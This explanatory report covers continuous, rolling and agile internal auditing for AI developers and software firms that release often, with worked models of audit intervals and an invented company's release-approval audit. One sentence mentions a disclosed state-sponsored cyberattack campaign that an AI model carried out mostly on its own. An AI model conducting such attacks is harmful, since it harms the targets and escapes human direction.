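# Continuous and agile internal auditing for companies that release software and AI models frequently

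## Internal audit and why frequent releases strain an annual plan

Internal audit is a function inside a company that independently checks its governance, risk management and controls, and reports to the board of directors. The discipline dates to the 1930s and is now standard at listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Its professional association is the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define assurance, the main product of the work, as a statement intended to raise confidence in an organisation's governance, risk management and controls, based on comparing them with set criteria. Auditors also give advice, but assurance takes about three quarters of their time, according to the survey of audit heads in the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026).

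The head of the function, usually called the chief audit executive, has two reporting lines. The board or its audit committee approves the audit plan, evaluates the chief audit executive and oversees their pay. An executive, often the chief financial officer, handles expenses and other day-to-day matters. In the Foundation's survey, which drew 373 respondents in late 2025, 85% of audit heads had the first kind of line to an audit committee, board or similar body. The arrangement exists because outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. The chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are.

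An external auditor is typically a separate accounting firm that checks whether a company's financial statements follow a recognised accounting standard. It reports to shareholders or members, who the Chartered IIA notes are outside the company's governance structure. Internal audit reports to the board and senior management and covers a much wider range of risks. Internal auditors need not be company employees. The British app-based bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced internal audit function and moved to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

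AI developers already commission another kind of check, the model evaluation, in which testers set a model tasks and measure what it can do. METR, an independent research organisation, has evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An internal auditor examines how the company handles these evaluations, including who chose them, whether the results reached the people who approved the release, and whether anyone overrode them. For example, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the auditor check cryptographically that the model version in production is the one that went through the safety evaluation, since even an excellent evaluation is worth little if the company released a different version. The two kinds of work overlap, because an auditor may also ask whether the evaluations are reliable.

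### Controls and the three lines

A control is an action or mechanism meant to keep a risk within limits. At a software company, it may be a rule that a second engineer approves every change, or a program that blocks harmful requests to a model. Auditors assess a control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if everyone followed it. They also assess its operating effectiveness, which is whether people and systems do follow it and whether it works when they do.

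A control can be well designed and still fail in operation. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident-handling policies, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them. An auditor who read only the policies could have been satisfied. Auditors can judge design largely by reading documents and understanding the system, but to judge operation they need logs, incident records, interviews and repeated tests. A fast release schedule puts the most strain on evidence about operation, because each release gives the control another chance to fail.

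The 2025 practice guide *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* describes how the IIA's Three Lines Model divides responsibility. Operating teams are the first line, and they own the risks and run the controls. Risk and compliance teams are the second line, and they monitor and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third line and gives independent assurance over the whole. At an AI developer, the engineers who train and release a model would sit in the first line, and a team that checks compliance with the company's safety policy would sit in the second. Internal audit checks the work of both without doing either job itself.

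### A conventional engagement

Auditors call a single audit an engagement. The University of Utah describes the sequence for departments about to be audited. It starts with a memo and an opening conference of about half an hour. The auditors then interview staff and read documents to narrow the scope. They spend most of their time on the next stage, fieldwork, which may last two to three months. During fieldwork, they compare system records with original documents and test the checks on the flow of information.

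When it ends, the auditors draft a report and hold a closing conference to settle disagreements. Managers typically get two weeks to respond to the recommendations. The final report includes their responses and goes to the university's president and the audit committee of its board. The auditors return later to check whether the improvements have happened.

An audit ends with a set of findings. Gomez and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an AI developer's incident logs keep too little of each conversation for investigators to work out what went wrong, because the routine deletion schedule had already purged key data. The audit report rates this finding as medium, explains its impact, recommends keeping data from flagged sessions for longer, and records management's reply, an owner and a due date.

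Other institutions publish similar timings. UNC Charlotte's *FAQs* give 6 to 12 weeks for most audits, and the SUNY Research Foundation says a typical audit takes about three months from kick-off to final report. Salt Lake Community College's *What occurs during an audit* sets a goal of three weeks between the end of fieldwork and a draft. Middle Georgia State University's *Internal Audit Process* sets a goal of 30 days for the same step, after which managers have three weeks to answer. However, University of Nairobi's *Audit reports* includes a warning from a veteran of several audit departments that issuing a report can take as long as performing the audit, and that negotiating the draft may add weeks.

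These are all academic or research bodies, and most of the figures are targets or typical values, so they are only a rough guide to a software company, where more of the evidence is in databases. The sequence still applies, because the IIA's standards cover the same steps for internal auditors everywhere, from planning and testing to a final communication and a check that management has done what it promised.

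### How a year fills up

The audit plan is the board-approved list of engagements for a set period, typically the next twelve months. The chief audit executive builds it from an assessment of company risks, ranks the areas that an audit could cover, and assigns days to the highest-ranked ones. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan for an AI developer allots 100 days in the first quarter to auditing the evaluations for dangerous cyber capabilities, 100 in the second to the safety classifiers (programs that block harmful outputs), and 80 in the third to incident response.

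By a rough calculation, an average audit team in an organisation with up to 5,000 employees could complete between 11 and 14 of these audits a year. The Foundation's survey found that such organisations have an average of 7.7 full-time auditors. If each works 200 days a year and spends three quarters of them on assurance, the team has about 1,150 days for audits. The estimate assumes that the days in the sample plan are days of one auditor's work and that the team reserves no time for unplanned audits. Across the survey, audit heads expected to give 17% of their plans to cybersecurity and other information technology, or about two audits out of a dozen. An AI developer would surely give more. Even so, a team of average size could not run a conventional engagement on every release if releases came every two weeks.

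### How old the evidence gets

The example company in the rest of this report is an invented AI developer. Each year it ships 26 model updates and makes 12,000 changes to its production systems, or one update every 14 days and about 33 production changes a day. One of its controls requires someone outside the training team to approve the safety evaluation before an update goes out. Internal audit tests that control once a year.

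Between annual tests, the age of the audit evidence rises steadily from zero to 365 days, so on an average day the evidence is about 182 days old. In that time the company has shipped 13 model updates and made some 6,000 production changes, and the auditors have not looked at the approvals for any of them. In general, if *T* is the number of days between audits and *r* the number of days between releases, then on average the evidence is *T*/2 days old and the company has made *T*/(2*r*) releases since the test.

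The board is worse off because it has to wait for the report. With Middle Georgia State University's timings of 30 days for the draft and 21 for the response, the evidence is 51 days old when the report arrives and 416 days old when the next one replaces it. Its average age over that time is about 233 days, or nearly 17 model updates.

This total is too low because it assumes the auditors gathered all the evidence on the last day of fieldwork. If they gather it evenly over ten weeks, it is five weeks old on average when fieldwork ends, and the total rises to about 268 days and 19 updates. Waiting for an audit committee meeting can add more time. In the Foundation's survey, 38% of audit committees met four times a year. If those meetings are evenly spaced, a report that has to wait for the next one is delayed by about six more weeks on average.

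How much this matters depends on the release interval. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, citing data that the research group Epoch AI published in 2024. That figure is now out of date, and it leaves out the smaller updates and changes to surrounding software that a release control may have to catch. An audit team should take the interval from its own company's release records. The table applies the annual audit and the 51-day reporting delay to several intervals.

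| Interval between releases | Releases since the evidence, average day | Releases since the evidence, with the reporting delay |
|---|---|---|
| 110 days (historical figure) | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 30 days | 6 | 8 |
| 14 days (example company, model updates) | 13 | 17 |
| 7 days | 26 | 33 |
| 33 a day (example company, production changes) | 6,000 | 7,700 |

An annual audit used to lag by about two major releases, which a board might have tolerated. When a company releases updates every two weeks, most of the updates customers have used since the last report are unaudited.

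### Which delay each method shortens

Three separate delays lie behind these numbers. First, a new risk may have to wait for next year's plan. If the example company's board approves the plan in January and a new system goes live in February, the auditors might not schedule an audit of that system for another eleven months. Second, months can pass between the first interview of an engagement and the final report. Third, auditors may test a control only once a year. Gomez and colleagues use two terms to distinguish the first delay from the third. Planning frequency is how often the company revises the plan, and execution frequency is how often it audits a given area.

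Continuous auditing is automated, recurring assessment of risks and controls by internal audit. It makes testing more frequent. For example, a script that reads the approval record of every model update each night would cut the interval between tests of that record from 365 days to one. In the IIA's guide, continuous auditing also includes automated risk assessment, and the results feed into the audit plan, so the method can help with slow planning too.

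Continuous monitoring uses the same kind of automated, recurring checks, but management runs them, either in the operating teams or in the risk and compliance teams. It also makes testing more frequent, and it can send warnings directly to the people who can fix a fault. Because monitoring does not by itself give the board an independent view, under the IIA's guide internal auditors test the monitoring and also run their own checks.

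Agile auditing applies methods from agile software development to audits, usually with short fixed work periods called sprints and frequent reporting. It can speed up individual engagements, but revising the audit plan during the year is a more direct remedy for slow planning. The IIA's guidance already encourages such revisions where conditions change quickly.

If agile auditing cut the example company's reporting delay from 51 days to 10 and the audit stayed annual, the average age of the board's evidence would fall from 233 days to 192. If the company kept its slow reports but tested the control every quarter, the average would fall to about 97. Faster engagements therefore do little to reduce the age of the evidence unless the team uses the time it saves to test more often. They may still be worthwhile because managers hear about a fault sooner and can start to repair it.

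### When an old finding still holds

The calculation so far counts days and releases, which don't directly measure whether a finding is still true. Gomez and colleagues sort audits of an AI developer by how fast their conclusions lose value. Conclusions about a model's own behaviour lose value fastest, because new models arrive and outsiders keep finding new ways around the safeguards. Conclusions about surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging, last longer, and those about governance, such as who has the authority to stop a release, last longest. The ranking is based on argument rather than measurements of how quickly real audit findings went out of date, but the reasoning is sound. The example company could ship all 26 of its updates in a year without changing the rule on who approves them.

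The reasoning applies better to a rule's design than to whether people follow it. People can stop following a rule even if its wording hasn't changed, perhaps because releases have become so frequent that approvers no longer read what they sign. A year-old audit's finding that the approval rule is well designed may still be valid, but its finding that people follow the rule covers only the updates the auditors sampled.

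Audit evidence can also become outdated without a release. Gomez and colleagues cite Anthropic, which doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, as a case where growth alone can change a company's risks before the next scheduled audit, especially when it creates new teams that depart from established processes. The release calendar is therefore a poor guide to how often each control needs retesting. Auditors have to ask whether the control, the people who operate it, or the threat it is meant to stop has changed since the last test.

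## Deciding how often to audit and when to change the plan

Threats can change within months. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people still closely directed the cyberattacks they carried out with its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign that AI carried out mostly on its own. Gomez and colleagues use the case to show how an audit plan can end up focused on outdated risks.

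A chief audit executive can revise the audit plan more often, so that auditors turn to new risks sooner, or have them audit the same area more often. The executive needs to decide on each separately because revising the plan takes a few days and another audit takes weeks.

### What the IIA requires

Under IIA Standard 9.4, the chief audit executive must base the audit plan on a documented assessment of the organisation's strategies, objectives and risks. They must carry out this assessment at least once a year, with input from the board and senior management. They must also update the plan in good time when the business, its systems or its controls change. The board must approve the plan and any significant change to it.

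The annual minimum therefore applies to the risk assessment. Gomez and colleagues say that a plan nobody amends during the year meets the IIA's minimum, but that is true only if nothing important changes. A company that launched a major product and did not amend its plan for the rest of the year would struggle to show that it had complied.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) offers advice on how often to revise the audit plan but sets no fixed rule. A company in a fast-changing environment may need an update every six months, every quarter or even every month. The IIA's 2025 practice guide, *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan*, encourages audit heads to assess risks more often than once a year, even continuously. The guide uses the words "at least quarterly" only for the current year of a plan that covers several years.

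The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets no interval for auditing a given area. In the guide's example, auditors review high-risk areas at least once a year or every 12 to 18 months, moderate-risk areas every 19 to 24 months, and low-risk areas every 25 to 36 months or not at all. Fintechs may have less freedom, since some financial regulators require certain audits at a minimum frequency even where the risk is low. For those audits, the IIA suggests doing no more than the law requires, spreading them over a longer plan, and relying on other assurance teams where possible.

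### Auditing more often or replanning more often

Gomez and colleagues compare four execution frequencies for an AI developer.

| When auditors test an area | Main cost or limit | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Findings may go out of date between audits | The baseline, best suited to governance and stable systems |
| Every three or six months | Weeks of work each time, for the auditors and the audited team | After serious incidents, and for the riskiest areas that change fastest |
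| Ad hoc, after an unexpected event | Takes auditors off planned work and gives weaker assurance | Important new risks that the plan does not cover |
| Continuously, through automated tests | Engineering work, specialist skills and secure handling of sensitive data | Alongside periodic audits, mainly for system controls such as logging |

Full audits every quarter are rare even in high-risk industries, partly because they burden the people being audited. Each audit adds interviews, document requests, walkthroughs in which staff show an auditor each step of a process, and follow-up on fixes. Schuett calls the result "assurance fatigue." If an audit takes 20 working days from a five-person safety evaluation team, an annual audit uses about 2% of the team's year and a quarterly one 8%. That time comes out of the team's evaluation work, so frequent audits could weaken the control they are meant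 to check.

Quarterly audits make more sense as a temporary measure. After a serious failure, several audits in a row can show whether the repair has lasted, and the company can hold back further releases until they show that it has. Automated tests put less strain on staff because they can read logs without anyone having to provide them, but they can't replace an interview about why a manager overrode a decision.

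Gomez and colleagues describe three ways to plan audits. A company can fix its plan for the year, review an annual plan at set times such as each quarter, or run a rolling plan that it changes whenever the risks change. They regard periodic updates as the minimum for an AI developer. A rolling plan gives the fastest response, but they call it ambitious because someone has to gather information about risks all year. They still see a use for the fixed plan as a baseline for measuring how far a company's risk ratings move in a year.

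Revising the plan takes little time, most of it the chief audit executive's. If each quarterly review takes six working days, four reviews take 24 days a year, or about 2% of the 1,150 days that an average team has for audits. Moving one 60-day audit from annual to quarterly would add 180 days, or 16%. It therefore makes sense to start by revising the plan more often. However, a new plan only changes where auditors gather evidence next, and some other audit has to wait.

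### A simple model of the best interval

A simple calculation can show how the best interval between audits depends on the cost of an audit, the chance of failure and the harm from failure. The model and its numbers are illustrative, and auditors have no standard values for its inputs.

Let *c* be the cost of one audit, *T* the number of years between audits, and *r* the expected number of control failures a year. Let *h* be the harm that a failure would do in a year if nobody found it. A failure can begin at any time between two audits, so on average it lasts *T*/2 before the next audit finds it. The yearly cost is then about

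*c*/*T* + *r* × *h* × *T*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*c* / (*r* × *h*))

The example company requires a second engineer to approve every production change. Suppose that auditing this control takes 60 working days, including the audited team's time, and that the control fails once every two years, so *r* is 0.5. While it is failing, the extra outages and repairs use up 80 working days a month, or 960 a year. The best interval is √(120/480), or half a year.

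| Interval | Audit cost a year | Expected harm a year | Total, in working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 720 | 20 | 740 |
| 3 months | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| 6 months | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| 12 months | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| 24 months | 30 | 480 | 510 |

The total changes slowly near its minimum. Auditing twice as often as the best rate, or half as often, raises the total by only 25%. The best interval depends on the square root of *h*, so an estimate of *h* that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of two. Rough estimates are therefore good enough for many ordinary controls.

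Now suppose the company automates the test, which cuts the work for each run from 60 days to 0.6. The best interval falls to 0.05 years, or about 18 days, and the yearly total falls from 240 days to 24. Cutting the work per run by a factor of 100 therefore justifies testing only ten times as often. The model leaves out the work of building and maintaining the automated test, which must be subtracted from the 216 days saved each year.

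It also leaves out the time between finding a failure and repairing it. If nobody repaired anything until the final report arrived 51 days later, the added harm would be about 67 working days a year, regardless of the interval. That is modest compared with the 240-day total for manual audits but nearly three times the 24-day total for automated tests, so a company that automates its tests also needs a faster way to report failures.

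Few teams have time to audit every control at its best interval. If the intervals from the formula would take twice the available days, the same mathematics leads to doubling all of them. Controls that take little time to test, or whose failure would be dangerous, still get the most frequent audits.

### Where the model fails

Real failures cluster around reorganisations, new systems and staff departures rather than arriving at a steady rate, so a test soon after one of these events is more useful than a test on a fixed date. People may also follow a rule more carefully when they expect an audit, so more frequent audits would lower *r*. Someone outside internal audit may notice a failure first, which would make long intervals less harmful than the formula implies.

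The biggest difficulty is *h*. A theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could do most of its damage on the first day, and finding the failed control a week later would not undo it. A catastrophic value of *h* only pushes the formula's interval towards zero, which no audit team can staff. Such a risk needs a control that acts before the harm, for example one that blocks a release until someone has approved the evaluation. The auditors can then test whether the block works and whether anyone can bypass it.

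Sometimes nobody knows *h* even roughly. If it could be anywhere from 960 to 96,000 days a year, the best interval between manual audits could be anywhere from half a year down to 18 days. The formula then gives little help, and the board has to decide how long it would accept not knowing about a failure.

### When a test can miss a failure

So far every test has found every failure. Suppose instead that each test finds an existing failure with probability *p*, and that a miss on one occasion makes a miss on the next no more likely. The first test comes *T*/2 after the failure on average. It takes 1/*p* tests on average to find the failure, so the auditors wait another 1/*p* − 1 intervals. The average detection delay, the time between a control's failure and its discovery, is

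*T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

A monthly test with a 25% chance of finding a failure takes 3.5 months on average to find it. A quarterly test with a 90% chance takes about 1.8 months. The quarterly test is faster on average even though it runs a third as often, so the board needs to know each test's chance of finding a failure as well as how often it runs.

Auditors can use the same probabilities to decide how often to test when the board limits how long a failure may go undetected. Suppose the board wants at least a 95% chance of finding a failure within three months, and each test has a 70% chance of finding it. Two tests would leave a 9% chance of missing the failure, and three would leave 2.7%, so monthly testing would meet the board's limit.

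All of this assumes that misses are independent, which they often aren't with automated tests. A script that checks whether an approval record exists will pass a record that someone approved without reading, and will do so every time it runs. A test that detects a quarter of failures might have a 25% chance of detecting each one, in which case repeating it helps. But it might instead detect one kind of failure every time and never detect the other kinds, which would leave three quarters of failures hidden however often it ran.

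In the second case, the company still needs manual audits. If the automated test catches a quarter of the failures in the second-engineer rule, the rate of failures left for manual audits to find falls from 0.5 to 0.375 a year. The best interval between manual audits then grows only from six months to about seven. Before cutting back on manual work, the auditors would need to know which failures the test can't detect, and they can learn some of this by planting known faults.

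### Running a rolling plan

A rolling plan is a ranked list, much like the backlog from which an agile team fills a sprint. The audits at the top have dates and staff, and the rest have yet to be scheduled. The Institute of Internal Auditors notes that some audit heads review the plan monthly to decide whether a change in risk justifies replacing a scheduled audit and whether they have enough staff to add a new one.

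To notice such changes, the auditors need a few risk indicators. At the example company, they could track the share of model updates that someone approved within an hour of receiving the evaluation, the number of emergency changes that skipped the normal review, and staff turnover in the evaluation team. Most of this information would come from management's systems. The IIA advises auditors to rely on management's information about risks only if they have concluded that the company's risk management works, so the auditors should check how the company produces the indicators before relying on them.

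A trigger is an event that makes the chief audit executive reconsider the plan straight away. The Institute of Internal Auditors lists acquisitions, changes of leadership, new laws, new systems and warning signs found during other audits. At a software company, incidents, reorganisations and some releases should also count. The team can't audit every update, so the example company could include only those that give the model a new kind of access, such as running code on customers' computers, or that change how the evaluation works.

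A trigger does not have to lead to an audit. The chief audit executive may decide that existing evidence is good enough, or ask the second line to look into it first. If an audit is necessary, the time can come from a reserve. The IIA advises chief audit executives to state in the plan what percentage of hours is set aside for contingencies and ad hoc requests, but it doesn't say how large the percentage should be. Past quarters are a reasonable guide. If unplanned work took 20, 45, 10 and 35 days in the last four quarters, a reserve of 30 days per quarter would have covered the average but run out in two of them.

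A generous reserve wastes little if the team has other work ready. The IIA recommends that the plan also list the audits the team would do next if it had more resources. The auditors can start on these when a quarter passes without surprises, and the board can use the list to judge whether the team is large enough.

The board has to approve significant changes to the audit plan, but many audit committees meet only four times a year. The IIA advises the chief audit executive, the board and senior management to agree in advance which changes count as significant, and gives postponing an audit of a significant risk as an example. If a significant change can't wait for a meeting, the chief audit executive tells the board at once and gets formal approval as soon as possible. Smaller changes can go ahead without the board's approval.

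A flexible audit plan creates a risk, because an executive who dislikes an upcoming audit may find an urgent reason to postpone it. A record of every postponed audit, with the reason and the name of the person who asked, would let the board see a pattern. The company could also require board approval to postpone the same audit a second time.

### How many audit teams plan this way

Survey evidence suggests that rolling plans were still uncommon in the late 2010s. In *Continuous Auditing and Risk-Based Audit Planning*, Eulerich, Georgi and Schmidt surveyed chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. They sent the questionnaire to 2,450 people and received 417 responses, of which the 264 complete ones formed their main analysis. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strong), respondents rated their use of rolling planning at 2.38 on average and their use of information from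 continuous auditing in planning at 2.35. Both averages include some incomplete responses.

Teams that used rolling plans tended to use them heavily, a split that the averages don't show. These teams were also more likely to use continuous-audit results in their planning. Each step up the five-point scale for rolling planning was associated with about 25% higher odds of reporting greater use of those results. The link was stronger for teams that relied on data analysis to prepare their audits and for those that valued working with the external auditor. Larger companies and listed companies used the results less.

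Heads of teams that used continuous-audit data in planning also reported more audits a year and rated their own contribution more highly. The survey can't show whether using the data caused these differences. A well-funded team might have good data, a rolling plan and more audits because it has more people. Eulerich and colleagues also let respondents define continuous auditing themselves. They first presented the work in 2019, so the adoption figures are probably too low for today.

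### Rapid reviews and limited assurance

When a trigger requires an answer within weeks, auditors can run a rapid review, a short engagement with a narrow question. Gomez and colleagues say these reviews usually take six to eight weeks and cite the Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

In 2025 the Global Fund cut the budgets it had already approved for countries by $1.43 billion, or 11% on average, after becoming unsure how much of its donors' promised money would arrive. The Global Fund's *Rapid Assurance Review* (2025) covers how managers made the cuts. They first reduced the projected unspent part of every grant by the same percentage, then adjusted the results for conditions in each country. The process took six and a half weeks. The report doesn't state how long the review itself took.

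The organisation's inspector general, whose office does its internal auditing, examined the process while managers were still designing and running it. The reviewers checked the data and assumptions behind the cuts, whether managers applied the formula consistently, and how managers decided on the adjustments. They did not review the formula's design, which managers had already discussed with the board. They found no material problems, but noticed that regional managers had offset increases for some countries with cuts to others in the same region, without considering needs elsewhere. A central panel and later reviewers reversed those adjustments.

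The reviewers gave feedback along the way, so managers could use it before the process ended. The published report is dated 4 September, about eight weeks after managers had finished. A company that copies the method should decide who needs the findings quickly. If the board needs them before a release, it also needs a short interim conclusion.

The Global Fund warns that haste in this way of working can lower the quality of the evidence, and that reviewers who comment on a process while it takes shape may lose some independence from it. The inspector general's office tries to limit both risks by adding quality checks and leaving all decisions to managers. When the data is too poor, reviewers can use one of the office's four ratings to report that they were unable to reach a conclusion.

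A rapid review usually gives limited assurance, which means that the auditors have done fewer tests or seen less evidence than in a normal audit, so their conclusion is weaker. A normal audit gives reasonable assurance, which means that the auditors have enough evidence to consider the risk of a wrong conclusion low, though never zero. After a full audit of release approvals, the example company's auditors might conclude that the rule worked throughout the year, whereas after a rapid review they might say only that they found no sign of a breach in the few approvals they examined. Boards can easily miss the difference. Even the Global Fund's report describes its review as giving limited assurance in the main text and reasonable assurance in a panel beside it.

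Rapid reviews also take people away from other audits. The Global Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the inspector general's office, records that the office paused its country audits to make room for them. Its 52 full-time staff could not do both. The office told the board that the reviews gave weaker assurance than its standard audits, but the Global Fund used the method again in 2026 to review its grants in Mozambique.

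### One quarter at the example company

Suppose the example company has an audit team of average size, with 288 days for audits in the second quarter. The Institute of Internal Auditors suggests calculating such a figure by starting with total working hours, usually 2,080 a year for each full-time employee, and subtracting leave, training, meetings and other time not spent on audits or follow-up. The team audited release approvals in the first quarter and will audit them again in the third. The board has approved the plan in the middle column for the second quarter.

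| Work in the quarter | Days in the approved plan | Days after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | 100 | 100 |
| Incident response | 80 | 80 |
| Deletion of customer data | 40 | 0 (moved to the third quarter) |
| Follow-up on earlier findings | 30 | 30 |
| Monthly plan reviews | 8 | 8 |
| Reserve: review of a failed update | 0 | 25 |
| Reserve: unspent | 30 | 5 |
| Rapid review of release approvals | 0 | 40 |
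| Total | 288 | 288 |

In week three, an update fails and the engineers can't restore the old version for several hours. The auditors use 25 days of the reserve to find out why. In week five, the company moves its safety evaluation team under the head of training. A rule requires someone outside the training team to approve each evaluation, but the people who used to do this may now be part of that team. The auditors found in the first quarter that the rule worked, but they tested it under the old reporting structure.

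The reorganisation is on the list of triggers, and the chief audit executive decides on a six-week rapid review. It will take 40 days of auditors' time, but only five days remain in reserve. The audits of model access and incident response have already started, so the audit of customer data deletion has to wait. The company treats data deletion as a significant risk, so the chief audit executive tells the board that day and asks for formal approval at the next meeting.

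About three updates will ship during the review. The auditors can examine each approval, interview the approvers and check who can now overrule them. This is enough for limited assurance about the new arrangement, but not to show that the rule will hold through a busy release season, so the full audit stays in the plan for the third quarter.

The chief audit executive can estimate how many working days would be lost by delaying the other audit. Suppose the deletion control fails once every two years, and each failure creates 240 working days of corrections and complaints a year. The team last tested the control a year ago, so the expected number of hidden failures is about 0.5. Each would create 60 days of work over another three months, so the expected loss from waiting is about 30 days. The rapid review adds 40 days of work, because the deletion audit still has to happen. Changing the plan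 therefore takes up about 70 working days, a third of one auditor's year.

The benefit is harder to estimate because the harm from a badly evaluated model could be very large. The chief audit executive can still ask the board to decide, explaining that 70 working days of work would let the company find out about three months earlier whether anyone independent is still approving its releases.

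## Running a single audit in sprints

The example company's auditors have planned a full audit of release approvals for the third quarter. In a conventional engagement, they would finish planning before they started testing, and finish testing before they drafted a report. Agile auditing splits the work into sprints instead, and managers hear the findings at the end of each one. It usually follows Scrum, a method for running software projects that the developers Jeff Sutherland and Ken Schwaber codified in the 1990s.

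### How Scrum carries over to an audit

A Scrum team has a product owner, who ranks the work and answers for the result. In *Agile Internal Audit*, a guide by KPMG, which sells advice on the method, the head of internal audit usually takes this role. A scrum master, who can come from another department, keeps the team to the method and tries to clear obstacles, such as an unanswered data request. The auditors decide among themselves who does which task.

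The audit begins with a short plan. The IIA's *Agile Auditing*, which summarises a book by the audit director Rick Wright, advises auditors to agree with managers on the scope, main objectives and known problems, but to leave the detailed tests for later. KPMG suggests phrasing the purpose as a hypothesis, such as "process X is effective", so that everyone knows what the evidence has to confirm or refute.

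The auditors then fill a backlog with the questions they want to answer. They can rank them by risk, so the first sprint covers the controls over the greatest risks. They can also group them by topic, which lets a specialist join for a single sprint. Wright's sprints last one to four weeks, most often two, while KPMG's last two to five days.

| Step | Audit run by Scrum | Conventional audit |
|---|---|---|
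| Opening plan | Sets scope, objectives and main risks | Also sets out every test in detail |
| Backlog | Ranks open questions, and the team can reorder them | A work programme lists tests in a mostly fixed order |
| Sprint planning | The team picks the top questions and designs tests for them | Auditors design the tests once, before fieldwork |
| Daily meeting | Auditors briefly compare progress, plans and obstacles | Auditors give updates when someone needs them |
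| Sprint review | Managers discuss the findings and can start repairs | Managers may first see the findings in a draft report |
| Retrospective | The team changes how it works before the next sprint | Any such review usually waits until the audit is over |
| Final report | Brings the sprint findings together | Presents most findings formally for the first time |

A sprint ends on its set date even if some tests are unfinished. Those tests go back into the backlog, where they are weighed against all the other work for the next sprint. This keeps an audit from running late, but someone has to decide what the team will leave untested.

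After each sprint, KPMG has the team choose whether to carry on as planned, change the remaining sprints based on the findings so far, or stop and report because it already has enough evidence. Conventional auditors can change course too, but by then they have usually written detailed tests and would have to discard some of that work.

In conventional audits, good auditors also warn managers about a serious fault before the report is ready. Sprint reviews therefore make the most difference to ordinary findings, which might otherwise wait for the draft report. They also reveal disagreements about facts while the auditors can still run another test.

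### Working nimbly without Scrum

Wright's book distinguishes capitalized "Agile", a defined method such as Scrum, from lowercase "agile", any effort to make audits quicker and less wasteful. An audit team that gets access to the logs before it starts, shares draft findings every Friday and stops writing memos that nobody reads is agile in the second sense, even without a scrum master or retrospectives.

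Some teams use only a Kanban board, which shows each task as a card in a column such as "to do", "doing" or "done". Kanban also limits how many tasks can be in progress at once. It has fewer rules than Scrum and is easier to adopt.

Scrum is most useful when several auditors work on the same question and early results could change later tests. It helps much less when a single auditor repeats last year's tests on a stable control. Lucas (2023), in *Beyond Agile Auditing*, warns that organisations too often treat agile auditing as a fixed set of steps and end up with "a shiny new label on the same old behaviors". Lucas, who has worked as an auditor and on an audited team, prefers to pick individual practices to suit each case.

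### Three sprints at the example company

The company has shipped 13 updates since the auditors last fully tested the rule that someone outside the training team must approve each update. Three auditors will work on this audit full time for three two-week sprints, which comes to 90 working days between them.

Their opening backlog has three questions, one for each sprint: whether the right person approved every update before its release, whether the approvers examined the evidence, and whether the approvers have completed their annual training. The results of the first sprint change this order.

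| Sprint | Question | Tests | Finding at the sprint review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did someone outside the training team approve each update before release? | Match all 13 release records to approval records and to the reporting lines on that date | Twelve approvals are valid, and one came five hours after the release |
| 2 (changed) | Who can release an update without approval? | List the accounts with permission, and try to release a dummy update in a test copy of the pipeline | Eleven people can use an emergency route, six of them in the training team, and nobody reviews its use |
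| 3 (changed) | Do approvers examine the evidence, and does the repair to the emergency route work? | Interview the approvers, check whether they opened the full results, and repeat the dummy release | Approvers signed four of the 12 valid approvals without opening the full results, and the repaired route blocks the training team |

At the first review, the release manager explains that the approval was late because engineers used an emergency route, which skips the approval step when an update has to go out at once. This route might let anyone on the training team bypass the control, so instead of recording one late approval and moving on to their second question, the auditors ask the chief audit executive to approve a change of scope. They then examine the emergency route in the second sprint, move the question about evidence to the third, and drop the question about training from the audit.

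After the second review, managers restrict the route to three people outside the training team and require a review of each use within one working day. They finish in week five, in time for the auditors to test the repair with a dummy release, which fails as it should. But nobody has had to use the new route in a real emergency, so the auditors can conclude that the repair is well designed but not yet that people follow it. They schedule another test for the next quarter.

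Managers learn about the late approval on day 14. If the same auditors had spent six weeks on fieldwork and 30 days on a draft, managers might have first read about it on day 72, after four more updates. A conventional auditor who found the gap in the emergency route, however, would probably have warned someone that day.

The board benefits only if the work after the last sprint also becomes faster. The board gets the report on day 52 if the auditors finish it ten days after the third sprint, but on day 93 if drafting and responses take 51 days. Ten days is plausible because managers have already discussed each finding, but the chief audit executive still has to reserve time for the final review.

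### What the final report has to contain

The IIA's standards require the final report to include the audit's objectives and scope, the findings and their significance, and a conclusion about the activity as a whole, so combining the sprint summaries is not enough. The report must also explain any limits on the scope and identify who will fix each problem and when they should finish.

For the example company, the auditors would conclude overall that the approval rule is well designed but did not work effectively in the period. One update went out without approval, and approvers signed four others without looking at the full results. The auditors would report the late approval and the emergency route as a single finding, because the late approval resulted from the emergency route.

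The report would also describe the repair and how little evidence there is so far that people follow it. A reader who saw only the last sprint's result might think the control had worked all year. Finally, the report would explain why the auditors dropped the question about training, so that the board doesn't assume they checked it.

Some teams replace the written report with a more visual format. KPMG describes a "gallery walk", in which auditors pin up their results on brown paper and talk managers through them. Auditors can change the format but not the content, and board members who didn't attend still need a written record. In *Enquete 2026* (DIIR, IIA Austria and IIA Switzerland, 2026), a survey of 699 audit heads in the German-speaking countries, 86% used only the classic written report.

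### Meeting the standards with less paperwork

The standards require a supervisor to guide the auditors throughout the engagement and confirm that the evidence supports their findings. KnowledgeLeader's *Agile Auditing Techniques and Strategies*, from the consulting firm Protiviti, suggests building these reviews into the daily meetings. The meetings work for questions such as whether a test is on track, but the supervisor still needs to read the evidence. At the example company, the supervisor would set aside a few hours before each sprint review to do this and sign off on every test that supports a finding.

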